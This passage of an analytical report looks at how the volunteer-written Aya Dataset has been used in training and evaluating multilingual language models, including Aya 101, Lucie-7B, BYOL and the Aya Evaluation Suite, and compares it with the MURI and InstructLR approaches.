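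The same approach, with 100 pairs sampled per language, would require reading about 6,500 Aya pairs. If 20 of a language's 100 pairs were faulty, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points either way. Auditors who do not speak the language could find missing instructions and many wrong labels, but fluent speakers would have to check facts, dialect and tone. For Zulu and Sindhi, those speakers would have to be people who had not written any of the data.

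## How other projects have used the dataset

Developers have trained models on the Aya Dataset, translated its pairs into other languages and tested models on its held-out prompts. Makers of newer datasets also compare their work with "Aya", though the name can refer to a model or a set of translations that contains little or none of the volunteers' writing.

### Aya 101

Cohere For AI was the first to use the dataset. In 2024, Üstün and colleagues fine-tuned mT5, a 13-billion-parameter model, to make Aya 101. mT5 was already dated, but it covered 101 languages, more than any other open model. Aya 101's scores are now outdated, but the team's comparisons of training mixtures are still worth reading because they are the closest anyone has come to measuring what the volunteers' prompt-and-response pairs contribute.

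The training run had room for 25 million examples, and the available sources held 203 million. Sampling in proportion to size would have given the 199,500 Aya pairs about 0.1% of the run. Üstün and colleagues gave them far more weight by repeating them. More than half of the pairs (56%) were in low-resource languages, compared with 14% of the examples in xP3x, an enlarged version of xP3 and the biggest source. The team tried three mixtures:

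| Mixture | Weight of Aya Dataset | Times each pair appeared | Multiple choice | Translation into English | Translation from English | Summaries | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-annotation-heavy | 25% | 31 | 73.9 | 25.1 | 18.9 | 22.2 | 77.9 |
| Template-heavy | 20% | 25 | 75.1 | 25.0 | 18.6 | 23.2 | 78.8 |
| Translation-heavy | 10% | 13 | 73.9 | 29.1 | 19.0 | 22.0 | 77.8 |

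Higher scores are better in every column. The repetition figures follow from the weights and the size of the run.

Üstün and colleagues write that the human-annotation-heavy mixture generally did worst. They suspect overfitting, with the model memorising pairs it had seen more than 30 times. The scores above don't fit this well. That mixture tied for last on multiple choice and wasn't last in any other column. The template-heavy mixture repeated each Aya pair nearly as often, yet it came top in three columns. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of giving the volunteers' pairs more weight, because the rest of the data varied too. Machine-translated data made up 70% of the translation-heavy mixture but only 45% of the human-annotation-heavy one.

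It also left out writing open-ended answers, the task those pairs seem best suited to. Üstün and colleagues compared only the other two mixtures on that task, with GPT-4 as the judge. GPT-4 preferred the translation-heavy model's answers 47% of the time and the template-heavy model's 31% of the time. The team released the translation-heavy model as Aya 101, so the Aya Dataset had a weight of 10% in the final training mixture.

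Another experiment came closer to isolating the effect. Üstün and colleagues began with xP3x and added templates, then translations, then the human-annotated pairs. Each addition improved the open-ended answers. This is evidence in the Dataset's favour, but it depends on GPT-4's judgement. In other comparisons, GPT-4 agreed with human raters 70% to 77% of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with each other. Üstün and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 may have favoured longer answers.

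Professional annotators who read Aya 101's output found repetition, factual errors and odd word choices, as well as grammar mistakes, especially in Russian and Serbian. Üstün and colleagues suspect that errors in the translated training data caused many of these faults. If so, that is a reason to use more human-written data, but 199,500 such pairs were too few to replace the millions of translated ones.

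A later model in the family, Aya 23, covers 23 languages. At least 42 of the Dataset's 65 languages therefore fall outside its range.

### Lucie-7B

Lucie-7B is an open model from a French project led by the software company LINAGORA. Gouvert, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset*, describe two fine-tuned versions. For one, they wanted instruction data that no large commercial model had written, and they found little outside English. They took 10,199 pairs from the Aya Dataset, in the five languages that Lucie-7B covers:

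| Language | Aya pairs | All fine-tuning pairs in the language | Aya share |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3,944 | 118,930 | 3% |
| French | 1,422 | 24,756 | 6% |
| German | 241 | 16,771 | 1% |
| Italian | 738 | 1,108 | 67% |
| Spanish | 3,854 | 32,947 | 12% |

Another 20,000 examples were French–English translation exercises, which brought the total to 214,512. The Aya Dataset supplied about 5% of the total. It mattered most in Italian, where the only other source was OpenAssistant. In German and Spanish, most of the remaining data came from OpenAssistant or machine translations of Dolly.

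To keep Lucie from introducing itself as another company's model, Gouvert and colleagues removed any example whose answer contained a word from a list that included "ChatGPT", "OpenAI", "Claude", "Gemini" and "Mistral". Applied literally, the rule would also remove a correct French answer about Claude Monet. It can't have removed many English Aya pairs, because the Dataset has about 4,200, including 250 test prompts, and Lucie's data contains 3,944, nearly all the rest. The rule also misses chatbot text that doesn't name its source, such as the answer about Colombo's "rich tapestry of traditions".

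No experiment isolates the effect of the Aya pairs. The other version of Lucie was fine-tuned without them, on 1.38 million examples, 92% of which were synthetic. It scored nearly 20 points higher on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. The two versions scored about the same on the multilingual benchmarks, even though the version without Aya data had no German, Italian or Spanish fine-tuning data.

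The human-written pairs may still have been useful. Many of the benchmarks were translations of English tests, which Gouvert and colleagues admit makes cultural bias hard to assess. A model could learn a good deal about Italian life from 738 Italian pairs without scoring any higher on a translated science test.

In the last phase of pretraining, the base model for both versions took 10% of its data from the French, German, Italian and Spanish parts of the Aya Collection. The Collection includes the Dataset, so the synthetic version may also have been trained on some of the volunteers' pairs.

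### Translating the pairs into Chichewa and Māori

The Aya Dataset has too few pairs in some languages for this kind of direct training. Microsoft researchers used it for *BYOL* ("Bring Your Own Language"), a method for adding a language to an existing model. They had 688 original Aya pairs in Chichewa and none in Māori, so they machine-translated Aya pairs from five high-resource languages. This raised the Aya portion to 10,884 pairs in Chichewa and 10,196 in Māori.

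The main text of *BYOL* lists the five source languages as English, French, Dutch, Spanish and Italian, but its data table has German instead of Dutch. The table is probably right, because Lucie's counts for its five languages add up to 10,199, only three more than the number of pairs the Microsoft team translated.

The Microsoft team used translation to make the Chichewa portion almost 16 times as large, with better tools than the Aya project had in 2023. To choose a translation system, the team translated English sentences into Chichewa and back, then measured how closely the results matched the originals. On BLEU, which scores overlapping words and phrases from 0 to 100, Azure Translator scored 44.9, while a version of NLLB, the translation model the Aya project used, scored 18.3. This test can miss mistakes that cancel out on the way back, but they are unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

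Chichewa speakers did not choose the subjects of the extra pairs. A French answer about *La Sagouine*, for example, would become a Chichewa answer about Acadian literature, which might be grammatical but would be of little help to someone asking about Malawi. The sources are still more varied than those of datasets translated wholly from English. Judging by Lucie's counts, about 61% of the translated pairs were originally in Spanish, French, Italian or German. The English pairs came largely from people who spoke English as a second language, so they may include subjects such as the festivals of Colombo.

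The 688 native pairs were only about 0.1% of the 719,628 examples used for Chichewa fine-tuning, and the entire Aya portion was 1.5%. Nearly all the examples came from SmolTalk2, a general instruction dataset that the team used both in English and in translation. The team made two passes through the data, so the model trained on each native pair only twice, whereas Aya 101 trained on each of its pairs about 13 times. Repeating the native pairs more often would have been an easy way to give them more influence, at some risk of overfitting.

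The finished models did well. The 4-billion-parameter model averaged 50.9 on Chichewa tests, compared with 36.9 for Gemma 3, the Google model it was built on. But much of the improvement seems to have come before fine-tuning. Further pretraining on Chichewa and English text had already raised the base model from 40.0 to 51.8 on a similar set of tests. *BYOL* reports experiments on the pretraining text, choice of base model and method of combining models, but none that removes or replaces the Aya pairs.

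Its benchmarks also could not have shown what translation loses, because the 12 used for the average scores are translated tests, most of them by machine. A model that knew nothing about Malawi would not be at much of a disadvantage on them.

### The test prompts

The Dataset's 1,750 held-out pairs serve as a test of open-ended answers. There are 250 each in Arabic, Chinese, English, Portuguese, Telugu, Turkish and Yoruba. Cohere For AI's *Aya Evaluation Suite* (2024) combines them with two sets of prompts from Dolly:

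| Test set | Prompts | Languages | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-annotated | 1,750 | 7 | Aya volunteers |
| Machine-translated Dolly | 23,800 | 101 | 200 English prompts, translated by NLLB |
| Human-edited Dolly | 1,200 | 6 | The same 200 prompts, corrected by professional editors |

Annotators chose the 200 Dolly prompts to avoid references to particular cultures or places. One asks how to escape from a helicopter trapped in water, which is about as relevant to Telugu speakers as to English speakers. This makes it easier to compare a model's performance across languages, but the prompts don't test what the model knows about the places where those languages are spoken.

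The translated prompts are also less reliable. The editors changed many of them, even though all six languages they worked on are high-resource. No one corrected the translations in the remaining languages, and NLLB probably handled many of those languages worse. A low score in Kanuri could mean that the model writes poor Kanuri or that the translated prompt made no sense. Cohere For AI recommends reporting results on the machine-translated set together with results on one of the other two.

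The human-annotated prompts avoid translation errors, but they cover only seven languages, two of which, Telugu and Yoruba, are low-resource. They may also be less local than the description "culturally grounded" suggests, since the sample prompt in the *Aya Evaluation Suite* asks which day is known as Star Wars Day.

Üstün and colleagues used the human-annotated prompts to compare Aya 101 with the Bactrian-X model. They couldn't use the Dolly prompts because Bactrian-X had been trained on translations of all of them. They also left out Portuguese and Yoruba, one of the two low-resource languages, because there were no published figures on how well GPT-4, the judge, handled either language. Bactrian-X had a 60% win rate in English, while Aya 101 had an average win rate of 82% in the other four languages.

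The English figure, based on 250 prompts, has a margin of error of about six percentage points. A bigger concern is that Aya 101, unlike Bactrian-X, had trained on pairs from the same volunteers, who followed the same guidelines, and possibly on edited versions of the test pairs themselves. This is unlikely to explain a lead of about 82% to 18% by itself, but the test would be fairer for two models that had never seen Aya data.

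### Datasets that need fewer people

Recruiting volunteers is slow, so other researchers have looked for ways to produce instruction data in low-resource languages with little human work. In *MURI*, Köksal, Thaler and colleagues (2024) generated instructions to match existing human-written texts. Their software takes a text, such as a Persian encyclopedia article on Michel Foucault's idea of heterotopia, and translates it into English. A language model then writes an instruction that the text could answer, such as "Explain the concept of heterotopia as described by Michel Foucault." The software translates this instruction into Persian and pairs it with the original article.

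Only the question is translated, so the model learns to write from text by Persian speakers. The method produced 1.7 million pairs in 194 languages. How-to articles and existing datasets brought the total to 2.2 million pairs in 200 languages, about 11 times the size of the Aya Dataset.

The drawback is that nobody wrote the texts as answers. Native speakers rated 30 instruction-answer pairs in each of 13 languages, and found stray headers, footers and other leftovers from web pages in all 13. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave the match between instruction and answer an average of 4.0, but only 2.9 in Korean. In Bavarian, which has no standard spelling, more than half of the supposed instructions weren't phrased as instructions. However, 30 pairs per language is a small sample.

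Köksal and colleagues fine-tuned the same mT5 model that Aya 101 was based on. Their model averaged 36.0% across 31 languages on a translated multiple-choice test of general knowledge, while Aya 101 averaged 37.3%. Guessing would have scored 25%, so neither did well. Aya 101 led in every language except Malayalam and Vietnamese. But these results compared two whole training mixtures, and the volunteers' pairs had only a 10% weight in Aya 101's.

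All the "Aya" examples in another *MURI* experiment were translations, so it did not test the human-annotated Aya Dataset. Köksal and colleagues chose ten languages that the dataset did not include, such as Welsh, Lao and Kazakh, and trained a separate model for each on up to 15,000 of the translated examples. Adding *MURI* pairs raised average accuracy on a text-classification test from 35.1% to 37.2%, though the larger training sets could explain some of the gain. In open-ended writing, the models beat human-written answers less than 4% of the time with or without the *MURI* pairs.

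By late 2025, language models could write passable text in some languages that had almost no instruction data. *InstructLR* used this ability to produce 50,000 instruction-answer pairs in each of three West African languages: Zarma, Bambara and Fulfulde. For Zarma, one model wrote instructions in French on 20 topics, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro translated them and wrote the answers in Zarma. To keep Gemini from inventing words, its prompt included instructions to leave names such as Niamey unchanged and to keep technical terms that had no common Zarma equivalent. The automated checker, another Gemini model, used 3,000 clean sentences, 20 grammar rules and bilingual glossaries.

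People reviewed only the drafts that this checker had flagged or corrected. The other 42,902, or 86% of the Zarma data, went into the dataset unreviewed. Their error rate is therefore unknown, and a checker with only a basic grasp of Zarma could easily have missed some errors.

*InstructLR* fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on the Zarma pairs and compared it with the same model trained on machine-translated data. The *InstructLR* version scored 22.8 on BLEU, against 13.5 for the other, but the reference answers came from the same process as its training data, which gave it an advantage much like Aya 101's over Bactrian-X. More convincingly, native speakers preferred its answers in 78% of comparisons in Zarma, 84% in Bambara and 81% in Fulfulde. These results show that the method can beat plain machine translation, but the experiments did not include any Aya data, so it is unclear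 how the method compares with pairs written by fluent speakers.
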